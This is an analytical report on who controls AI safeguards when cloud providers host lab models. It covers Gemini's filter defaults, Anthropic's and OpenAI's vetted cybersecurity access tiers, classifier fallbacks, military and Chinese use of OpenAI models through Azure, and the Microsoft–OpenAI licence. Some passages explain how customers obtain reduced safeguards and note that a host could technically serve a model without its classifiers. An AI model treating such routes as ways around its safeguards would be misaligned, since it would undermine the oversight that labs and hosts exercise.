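Google is both the developer and the host, yet its default filters are looser than Microsoft's. This is evidence against the idea that filters become loose because the lab and the host are separate companies. Demand from business customers is a plausible alternative explanation, since some of them need looser filters whoever trains the model. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* advises companies that moderate content to turn off the built-in filters, which would otherwise interfere with their work. Google's guide for developers gives the example of a video game company that may want to allow more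 dangerous content in its dialogue.

Google appears to have changed Gemini's default from blocking medium-rated answers to blocking nothing, which supports this conclusion. Google owned both the lab and the cloud before and after the change, so separate ownership can't have caused it.

Customer demand doesn't fully explain why Google leaves Gemini's filters off by default. Google says it does so because it is confident in Gemini's training, and it doesn't cite customer pressure. The filters are also off by default on its developer API, which individuals with no bargaining power can use. If Google had mainly wanted to satisfy large businesses, it could have kept the filters on and let those businesses turn them off.

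Customer demand is a better explanation for the logging exemption, since the exemption depends on the customer's contract. But Google has removed one exemption and stopped publishing the form for another, and it seems unlikely that customers had stopped wanting privacy.

Comparing Google with Microsoft is also a weak test, because the two companies differ in more than who trained the model. They sell different models and may have different customers and views of their legal risk. A comparison within Google Cloud removes some of these differences, since the same host sells both its own and other labs' models. There, control is tighter when the developer and host are different companies. Google logs everything a Fable 5 customer sends and allows its employees to review flagged prompts, but it exempts large customers from human review when they use the cyber-permissive version of Argon.

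Anthropic's retention rule probably explains part of this difference. It can't easily explain all of it, because the addendum also lets Google enforce its own policies and keep data for twice as long as Anthropic requires. Google may want to more closely monitor models it didn't train and knows less about. It may also consider Fable and Mythos more dangerous than Argon, in which case the difference would have little to do with who owns the model.

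Google's example therefore shows that a company can filter loosely when it both develops and hosts a model, but it doesn't show that splitting those roles has no effect. Microsoft and Google could be making similar exceptions for different reasons, Microsoft to accommodate its customers and Google because it relies on its own training. OpenAI might also have persuaded Microsoft to keep stricter filters on Azure than Microsoft would have chosen alone. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations. Amazon also trains its own models, so comparing its rules for those with its rules for Claude would add a third case.

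Google's example is least useful for understanding what happens when a lab objects to a host's decision. If Google DeepMind wanted stricter filters on Gemini and Google Cloud refused, they could settle the dispute internally, and customers would see only the final setting.

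## Who approves reduced safeguards for cybersecurity and biology users

Anthropic and OpenAI block some cybersecurity and biology requests that their best models could answer well. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning the same help can serve a defender or an attacker. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal may both want to know whether a flaw in the hospital's software is exploitable. Both labs therefore run programmes that give vetted customers a model with fewer blocks. The labs vet these customers themselves, including some who buy the model through a cloud provider. However, Microsoft alone decides who may turn off its filter on Azure.

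### What Fable 5 declines to answer

Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they look for offensive cybersecurity techniques, such as building malware, and for a large share of dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design. They also look for attempts to extract the model's reasoning and for a few tasks in developing frontier AI models. Because they check everything the model reads, a web page or uploaded file can trigger a block even if the user's message is harmless.

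By default, Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to a less capable "fallback" model, which answers in the same conversation with a label showing that the model has changed. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still receives blocked cybersecurity requests, but Opus 5 now receives those about biology and chemistry. Both models have their own safeguards and may also refuse.

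Anthropic says the fallback triggers in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). That figure is an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about malware or viruses. Anthropic warns people doing security work to expect high fallback rates and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research for now.

The figure also dates from the launch. Anthropic has since updated the biology classifier and, after the model was suspended in June, worked with the US government on a new cybersecurity classifier, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5*. The rate could now be higher or lower.

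Anthropic accepts that the classifiers block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends this choice by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Forrester objects that Anthropic defines acceptable risk for research and security teams worldwide "without any real public governance structure".

### How the fallback differs between clouds

The classifiers also run when customers reach Fable 5 through a cloud provider, but what happens after a block varies by platform. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) explained that Anthropic's servers could retry a blocked request on Opus 4.8 for customers of its own API and of Claude Platform on AWS. Developers had to ask for this in each request. On Bedrock, Google's platform and Microsoft Foundry, customers had to build the retry into their own software.

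Suppose a drug company's application sends Fable 5 a toxicology question and a classifier blocks it. On Anthropic's API, Opus answers instead if the fallback is set up. On Bedrock, the application gets a refusal and has to resend the question to Opus itself. If the developers haven't planned for this, the user may see an empty reply.

AWS has described the fallback inconsistently. In its launch announcement, AWS told customers that Opus 4.8 would respond to harmful prompts, but its technical guide, *Claude Fable 5*, tells developers to expect refusals and handle them as normal responses. The guide is probably right, since it agrees with Bricken and colleagues.

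This difference affects convenience more than safety, because Fable 5 doesn't complete the blocked answer on any cloud. Differences between classifier versions could matter more. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and API on 6 August 2026, with Bedrock, Google's platform, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS "to follow". For a time, one service could have blocked a biology question that another allowed. The delay included services that Anthropic operates, so slow installation by cloud providers can't fully explain it.

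### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, for security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. It considered the model too risky for general release. The programme started with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In June, Anthropic invited another 150 organisations, including power and water companies and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

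Glasswing participants could access Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API, Bedrock, Google's platform or Foundry. Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice-president at Google Cloud, described it as available to "a select group" of Google's customers as part of Glasswing. Google may have suggested some of these customers, but Glasswing was Anthropic's project and Anthropic set the entry requirements.

Mythos 5 replaced the preview model in June 2026, the same day Fable 5 launched. Forrester describes the two as one model with a safety switch, but says Mythos 5 removes only some of Fable 5's safeguards. Access went to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. On Bedrock, the model was a limited-access preview because of its dual-use abilities.

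Anthropic now offers the latest version through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a small measure of how much the classifiers interfere with other work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

### How Anthropic vets cybersecurity customers

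Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers. They cover the newer Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
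| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier "in collaboration with the US government" but doesn't explain whether the government can veto an applicant. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

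Suppose a bank's in-house testers want to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in the bank's software. They apply for Red Team Access through Anthropic's portal and link the bank's cloud account to prove that they administer it. The bank has to document its security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. It also has to show the team's experience, for example through professional certifications, and attest to controls such as background checks.

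Anthropic makes the decision whichever cloud the bank uses, but the remaining steps differ. On Foundry, the bank turns on its tier in Anthropic's portal. On Google's Agent Platform, it must also accept Google's safety addendum and switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. On Bedrock, it can join only if it already has an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags, and Bedrock doesn't yet support this.

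Access to Mythos on a cloud starts about five business days after approval. A bank with a committed Anthropic contract fills in a short form and accepts a private offer in the cloud provider's marketplace. Anthropic then provisions the model.

This approval covers only the bank's internal work. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude on its clients' systems, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products in which the firm's customers write the prompts. This restriction largely avoids the problem that Microsoft's filter exceptions raise for public chatbots, where nobody vets the users.

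The cybersecurity programme leaves the biology safeguards in place. Life scientists apply separately through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

### OpenAI's two levels of Daybreak access

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two levels, Blue and Red, which relax different safeguards.

OpenAI normally uses separate software to screen cybersecurity requests to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Blue removes those guardrails for approved defensive work but leaves the model's training unchanged. Daybreak Red also gives approved organisations access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained further to improve its security skills and make it refuse less often.

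*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often each option completed requests for advanced cybersecurity work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the external safeguards made almost no difference on these requests because the trained refusals remained. OpenAI designed the test itself and chose especially sensitive requests, so the result is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with routine defence, its main purpose.

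Individuals can apply only for Blue and need a verified identity, a paid plan and a physical security key. Red is open to organisations, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. For each request, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risks. It says that buying a product or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI doesn't allow customers to extend Daybreak to their own customers.

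OpenAI applies tighter rules to its more capable models. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has approval for Red and someone switches Daybreak on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, requires another approval on top of Red. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" for cybersecurity risk and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", the level above.

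OpenAI also has a trusted-access route for biological research.

Both levels became available on Bedrock in August 2026. Customers must enrol with OpenAI. For GPT-5.6 Cyber, AWS's *Daybreak Red* tells them to then request access from AWS. AWS doesn't say whether it ever rejects customers OpenAI has approved. OpenAI lists only two Daybreak models for Bedrock, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber, so customers who want Astra with fewer refusals probably have to go to OpenAI directly.

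OpenAI may know little about what these customers do after it approves them. Amazon says customers can use either model on Bedrock without sharing data with OpenAI, and that "no one can access" their prompts or outputs. On its own API, OpenAI runs automated checks for suspicious activity and may limit a customer's access during a review. It isn't clear who does this on Bedrock, or how anyone would investigate a flagged request without reading it. Anthropic is stricter and limits its programme on Bedrock until the service supports human review.

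OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak don't mention Azure or Google Cloud, and Microsoft didn't mention Daybreak when it announced Astra. An Azure customer therefore has no documented way to get OpenAI's cybersecurity exceptions through Microsoft.

### Whether a cloud provider can grant an exception alone

Under the published rules, AWS and Google cannot exempt a customer from Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, and AWS cannot admit a customer to Daybreak without OpenAI's approval. The labs also vet the cloud providers themselves as users. Amazon and Microsoft joined Glasswing as partners, and OpenAI admitted Microsoft to its trusted-access programme for Microsoft's own security work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*.

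This limit seems to be contractual. AWS already runs the model behind both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock, so it could presumably serve that model to any customer without the classifiers, unless Anthropic has added a technical barrier. Anthropic therefore relies on AWS to respect its decision.

Cloud providers have more power to prevent an exception than to grant one. Bedrock lacks the review feature, which keeps out customers whom Anthropic might otherwise approve. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of the programme's rules, opened the programme to Foundry customers but not to those on Bedrock or Google's platform. Anthropic itself operates Claude on Foundry, which may have made it easier to extend the programme there first.

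Azure is the hardest case to judge because any cybersecurity screening there would have to be Microsoft's own. Microsoft alone could decide who is exempt, or it could choose not to do any such screening. A host that removes the outer safeguards gets something closer to Blue than to Red, so OpenAI's test suggests that the model would still refuse nearly all of the most advanced requests. The risk would be greater for less extreme requests, which the trained model is more willing to answer.

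### Whether labs keep the most dangerous decisions

It would be sensible for labs to approve exceptions for the most dangerous capabilities and leave ordinary content to the host. The lab has tested what its model can do in cybersecurity and biology, while the host knows its customers and can more easily judge whether a moderation company needs to read violent posts. OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Azure partly follow this division. OpenAI approves Daybreak customers, and Microsoft approves changes to the general filter.

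But the division isn't consistent. The filter that Microsoft can turn off on Azure also blocks plans for attacks, which aren't ordinary content. Microsoft also decided who could use Astra on Azure during the limited release, though those customers got access to the model and not necessarily weaker safeguards. Google doesn't control the filtering of ordinary content for Claude, because Anthropic supplies that model's filters.

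The company that built a safeguard is a better guide to who can waive it.

| Safeguard | Who built it | Who decides on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| General filter for GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Adjustable filters for Gemini | Google | The customer |
| Cybersecurity classifiers for Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier |
| Cybersecurity safeguards under Daybreak | OpenAI | OpenAI; AWS also handles access requests on Bedrock |

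Google built Gemini's filters but lets customers turn them off, so they fit this pattern less closely. Still, no host in these cases waives a safeguard that a separate lab built.

The labs set stricter conditions for more dangerous work. Anthropic requires more evidence for riskier work and involves the government for the highest tier, while OpenAI requires extra approval for its most capable cybersecurity model. The danger also gives the labs a reason to build these safeguards, and so to control the exceptions. If a lab relied on the host's own filter instead, the host would probably decide who could turn it off, however dangerous the field was.

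## OpenAI's usage rules and the military and Chinese customers of Azure

Azure customers accept Microsoft's rules, not OpenAI's, so Microsoft can sell an OpenAI model for uses that OpenAI bans on its own service. This difference in rules affected the Pentagon, the Israeli military and customers in China.

The contract shows whose rules applied, but not which company knew about a use and could stop it. A company may know about a use that its rules don't cover, or be able to stop a use it doesn't know about.

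### The Pentagon's tests in 2023

In early 2023, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses and high-risk government decision-making. OpenAI could ask customers to change what they were doing, and could suspend or close accounts for repeated or serious violations. That March, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military, spoke publicly about using tools like ChatGPT. Reporters asked OpenAI how it would enforce its ban in such a case. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied with a link to the policy.

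Microsoft started selling GPT-4 to US government customers in June 2023. It offered the model through Azure Government, a separate cloud for public bodies and their contractors, but the model ran in Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud. An agency kept its application and data in the government cloud and sent each query to the model over Microsoft's private network.

Microsoft recommended that these customers apply to change the content filters and switch off data logging, so that no record of their prompts would remain in the commercial cloud. If an agency followed this advice, Microsoft would have had little to review, and OpenAI had no access to Azure's logs in any case.

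The Pentagon was already an Azure Government customer. When the service launched, Data Center Knowledge carried a Bloomberg report that the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that collects and shares military research, would experiment with OpenAI's models.

In March 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, while OpenAI's ban on military use was in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises the report. Microsoft confirmed to WIRED that Azure OpenAI became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not confirm exactly when the Pentagon could first use it.

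There is little evidence that the Pentagon went through Microsoft to get past OpenAI's ban, as the word "workaround" suggests. The Pentagon was buying from an existing supplier, and on the day of the launch the press had named one of the offices involved. It is also unclear what the testers did with the models. The work of a military office that summarises research papers has little to do with warfare.

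Microsoft had to approve these customers, so it knew who they were and could have turned them away. OpenAI could have learned of the plan from the news, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft told OpenAI about particular customers. OpenAI could not have stopped the testers by suspending their accounts, because those accounts were with Microsoft.

### Microsoft's pitch for military uses

Microsoft also suggested military uses itself. On 17 October 2023, about three months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, a Microsoft employee gave a presentation called "Generative AI with DoD Data" at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* reports that the slides listed many defence uses for Azure OpenAI.

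One proposal was to use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, software that gives commanders an overview of the fighting and helps them coordinate strikes. Artificial images of tanks or runways, for example, might help the software recognise real ones. Microsoft said it had pitched this idea but had not begun to carry it out.

In The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), Microsoft said that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI said it took no part in Microsoft's presentation and had not discussed the proposed uses with US defence agencies. But OpenAI gave its own presentation at the same seminar, so it must have known that the Pentagon was interested in its technology.

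Microsoft's pitch is better evidence than the 2023 tests that the two companies' rules conflicted. A battle management system is plainly a military use, and Microsoft promoted it when OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses.

### OpenAI drops its military ban

OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024. The old version banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version dropped the general ban on military use. It told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

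OpenAI first said it rewrote the rules to make them clearer. It later said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI changed the rules to let its work with the Defense Department go ahead, amid confusion over whether that work broke them.

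Microsoft's sales may have made the old ban harder to defend, but nothing in these accounts shows that Microsoft asked for the change. OpenAI wanted to work directly with the Pentagon, which is enough to explain the change.

OpenAI would not say whether the new wording's ban on harm covered all military use. Shoker argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that vague and changeable rules let AI companies' leaders keep their options open. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and was often asked for feedback on the company's military policies, but presents the argument as a personal opinion based on public reporting.

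After January 2024, OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules were similar enough that most military purchases through Azure no longer involved an obvious conflict. In August 2024, Microsoft and the data company Palantir partnered to offer AI services centred on GPT-4 to US defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, according to Fortune (2024). In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI was authorised for US government work at every classification level.

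OpenAI still distanced itself from individual customers. In September 2024, US Africa Command, which oversees US military operations there, explained why it was buying Azure services without considering other suppliers, and listed OpenAI's tools among the features it considered essential. The whole purchase was worth less than $15 million, and the share for OpenAI's models isn't public. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it had no partnership with Africa Command and referred questions to Microsoft.

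### The Israeli military's purchases

The Israeli military began buying GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, about five months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, an investigation by +972 Magazine with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and The Guardian, bases this on leaked commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

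Purchases grew quickly after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza began. The published figures measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine | GPT-4 consumption since October 2023 | The period before the war | 20 times |
| +972 Magazine | Monthly consumption of all Azure AI services, October 2023 | The month before the war | 7 times |
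| +972 Magazine | Monthly consumption of all Azure AI services, March 2024 | The month before the war | 64 times |
| Associated Press | Use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI, March 2024 | Around the week before the attack | Nearly 200 times |

The last row comes from *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation that drew on internal company data. Its figure for March 2024 is about three times the magazine's, possibly because the two data sets have different starting points or cover different services. All four figures are multiples of an earlier level that neither outlet gives, so a large increase could still mean modest use if the military had barely used these tools before the war.

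The figures for all AI services also include a lot of use of products that OpenAI didn't make. GPT-4 accounted for about a quarter of the ministry's average monthly consumption in the first year of the war, and translation for about half. The Associated Press found heavy use of OpenAI models but couldn't tell which ones.

These numbers don't show what the military used GPT-4 for. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. +972 Magazine considers this a sign that soldiers may have used the tools for combat or intelligence, not only office work. But the records don't show whether GPT-4 ran on those systems.

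An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages, which it transcribed and translated. Analysts could then check this information against the military's own targeting systems. The Israeli military says that its analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine each one independently with senior officers. The officer described Azure as a whole, so the testimony doesn't establish that an OpenAI model helped choose a target.

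OpenAI didn't answer +972 Magazine's questions about what it knew. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company did not have a partnership with the Israeli military. That statement is consistent with the purchases, because an Azure customer doesn't need a relationship with OpenAI.

OpenAI loosened its usage rules in January 2024, but said that month that they still barred the use of its tools for "communications surveillance". If the military used GPT-4 to search intercepted calls, it was doing something that even the looser rules prohibited OpenAI's own customers from doing.

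OpenAI's remaining safeguard on Azure was the model's training. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it in 2026 to prioritise targets for drone strikes, and GPT-4 on Azure may have refused similar requests. But a request to translate a phone call or find a name in a long document looks harmless. The text alone doesn't show that an intelligence unit recorded the call without permission, so only a company that knows the customer can judge whether the request is harmless.

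### What Microsoft knew and what it cut off

Microsoft knew that the Israeli military was a customer and how much it was buying, and Microsoft staff worked closely with some units. +972 Magazine reports that the Defense Ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft for $10 million between October 2023 and June 2024.

In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, which included its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct.

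This was weak reassurance, because Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents but could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, the military's surveillance agency, and puts the number of calls in the millions. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

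On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled services to a unit within the ministry. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft reviewed its own financial records, emails and other business records without opening any of the ministry's files. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

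The cut-off may have included OpenAI's models, but Microsoft has not said so. Smith wrote that it covered specific cloud storage and "AI services and technologies" without naming any. The AI services could have been translation or transcription tools, which Microsoft also sells. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) cites sources who said Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken Microsoft's terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure. Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, so other Israeli units may have kept their access to GPT-4.

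Microsoft closed the outside investigation in 2026 without changing these findings. It promised stricter checks before deals with security agencies, regular policy reviews when political conditions shift and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Neither Microsoft nor Covington had looked at what the military stored. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had also examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If it wasn't, headquarters may have known less than the sales records suggest.

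Lawfare describes the cut-off as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Microsoft had that power, and there is no sign that it needed OpenAI's agreement. But its first review found no violation, and it used the power only in response to a newspaper investigation based partly on sources inside the unit.

The case is some evidence that a cloud provider can act as a check on a customer, though not on the lab. It is weaker evidence that providers will find misuse themselves, since Microsoft's abuse monitoring would not normally reveal what customers keep in storage.

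### Customers in China

OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China, but for some time developers there used it anyway, often through intermediaries. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries and territories on 9 July.

The Information reported in July that Azure customers in China could still use OpenAI's models. Microsoft told reporters that its offer had not changed and that eligible customers in China could use models running in data centres elsewhere. In October 2024, Chinese news outlets reported that Microsoft was restricting the service in mainland China to business customers. That would have brought Microsoft's policy closer to OpenAI's, but businesses there would still have had access through Azure.

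Microsoft's terms applied to Azure's customers in China, as they did to the Pentagon and the Israeli military. In China's case, though, OpenAI must have known that companies could still use its models, even if it didn't know which ones, because Microsoft had publicly confirmed the sales. OpenAI could block requests to its own servers, but only Microsoft could refuse an Azure customer.

How much this matters depends on why OpenAI blocked the traffic, which its list of supported countries doesn't make clear. If OpenAI wanted to keep its most capable models out of China, Azure left a large gap in the policy. If it was mainly worried about anonymous resellers or its own legal exposure, Microsoft's checks on business customers might have been an adequate substitute for the block.

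A lab's geographical limits can still apply when another company hosts its models. For example, Anthropic's list of supported countries also applies to Claude customers on Bedrock.

### How the two companies' military rules compare now

OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon directly. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, and in February 2026 it agreed to put its models on classified networks. It therefore has two sets of published limits, one in its usage policies and one it negotiated with the Pentagon.

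| | OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Microsoft's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military customers | Allowed since January 2024 | The Pentagon is the customer | Allowed |
| Weapons and harm | No developing weapons, harming people or destroying property | No directing autonomous weapons | No inflicting harm on individuals or organisations |
| Surveillance | No communications surveillance, as OpenAI put it in January 2024 | No mass domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of civilians |
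| Human control | Not part of the published wording on weapons | No high-stakes automated decisions | Customers must have human oversight |

Microsoft openly sells AI to militaries and proposed using DALL-E for battle management, so it evidently reads its ban on inflicting harm more narrowly than the literal wording. A literal reading would rule out much of what armies do, and the same is true of OpenAI's ban on harm.

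Microsoft's terms seem to protect more people from surveillance than OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Microsoft says its ban on the mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country. The contract language OpenAI published prohibits deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals". Someone in Gaza or Sudan would fall under Microsoft's rule but not under that clause.

How firmly the Pentagon agreement limits military use is also disputed. OpenAI says its restrictions are in the signed contract, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). But the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the February amendment, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI would enforce the restrictions. The Pentagon asked to use ChatGPT for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, according to Semafor's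 *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Anthropic lost its Pentagon deal in 2026 after insisting on limits.

A direct contract also lets the customer negotiate over the model itself. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but later withdrew that statement. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft.

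Whichever account is right, the Pentagon was asking OpenAI to change the refusals trained into the model, which Microsoft's filter exceptions leave in place. A lab that sells directly has a say in the contract, but a powerful customer then has a reason to press it to change the model.

OpenAI's limits on Pentagon use probably don't apply to a military unit that buys GPT through an ordinary Azure subscription, because that unit would have agreed to Microsoft's terms. The limits would still apply if the Pentagon has extended them to all of its purchases.

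### Whether OpenAI lost its authority or used it

OpenAI arguably never lost any authority in these cases, because it licensed its models to Microsoft voluntarily, knowing that Microsoft was a major defence contractor with its own rules. Letting a partner sell a model on the partner's terms is a way of deciding who may use it. OpenAI gave up choosing individual customers and gained about $13 billion in investment and a much larger market.

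OpenAI's later conduct fits this argument, because the company would probably have acted differently if it felt Microsoft had overridden it. Microsoft announced its government service openly, and there is no public record of OpenAI objecting. OpenAI then relaxed its own rules, referred questions about Africa Command to Microsoft and later sold directly to the Pentagon.

The argument is weaker for customers that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI could foresee in 2023 that Microsoft would sell to the US government, but it may not have foreseen the Israeli military's purchases or the war that followed. OpenAI still decided to let Microsoft choose customers, but that isn't the same as approving each one.

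OpenAI's control also depends on whether it can withdraw the permission it gave Microsoft. If it can't, it has given away part of its authority rather than delegated it. The closest evidence is the China block, when OpenAI tightened its own policy after licensing the models and Microsoft kept selling to Chinese customers. But no one has shown that OpenAI asked Microsoft to stop, so it may have lacked the power to end those sales or may have been content for them to continue.

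Even if the licensing argument is right and Microsoft took no control that OpenAI wanted to keep, OpenAI's published rules were misleading. Someone who read the military ban in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that armies could not use GPT-4. OpenAI also wasn't candid when reporters asked how it would enforce the ban. It could have explained that the ban didn't cover Azure, but it sent them a link to the policy.

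Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock show that licensing could have worked differently. OpenAI may have had less bargaining power because it depended heavily on Microsoft's money. But the gap between OpenAI's rules and Microsoft's sales came from the terms of their deal, not from the technology of hosting.

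## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and the joint safety board

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on Azure and has a licence to build them into its own products, such as the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistants. Microsoft designs these products, chooses their safeguards and decides when to release them.

The contracts behind the licence are not public, so outsiders have to rely on the summaries that the two companies have published.

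### How the licence has changed

Microsoft (2025) said in January that it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, in products like Copilot. The contract ran through 2030, and only Azure could offer OpenAI's API. Microsoft also named revenue sharing as a key term.

OpenAI's one way out of this arrangement was to declare that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do anything a human can. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise historic partnership* reports that Microsoft's rights would then have ended completely, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that OpenAI's board alone could make that declaration. This would have been a clumsy safety measure, because OpenAI couldn't have used it against one risky product without claiming to have built AGI. But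 it would have kept Microsoft from getting the most powerful future models.

The companies removed this exit in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that, under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Even if the panel confirmed the declaration, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

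That phrase is the only explicit safety condition in the announcement. Microsoft didn't explain what the guardrails were, who would judge them or what would happen if they were inadequate. The condition also seems to apply only to models developed after AGI, so it may place no limits on the ones Microsoft uses today.

Another term might limit risk indirectly. The agreement lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models are subject to "compute thresholds". If these thresholds limit how much compute Microsoft can use to train a model, they were loose, since Microsoft described them as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. They may also have been meant more to protect OpenAI from a competitor than to improve safety.

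Microsoft (2026) announced another amendment on 27 April. The licence still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft mentioned neither AGI nor any safety condition. The October guardrails may still apply, because the amendment didn't necessarily replace the whole agreement, but neither company has published the full terms.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
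|---|---|---|---|
| Licence lasts | Through 2030 | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive to Microsoft | Yes | Until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's API on other clouds | No | Only for US national security customers, until AGI | Yes |
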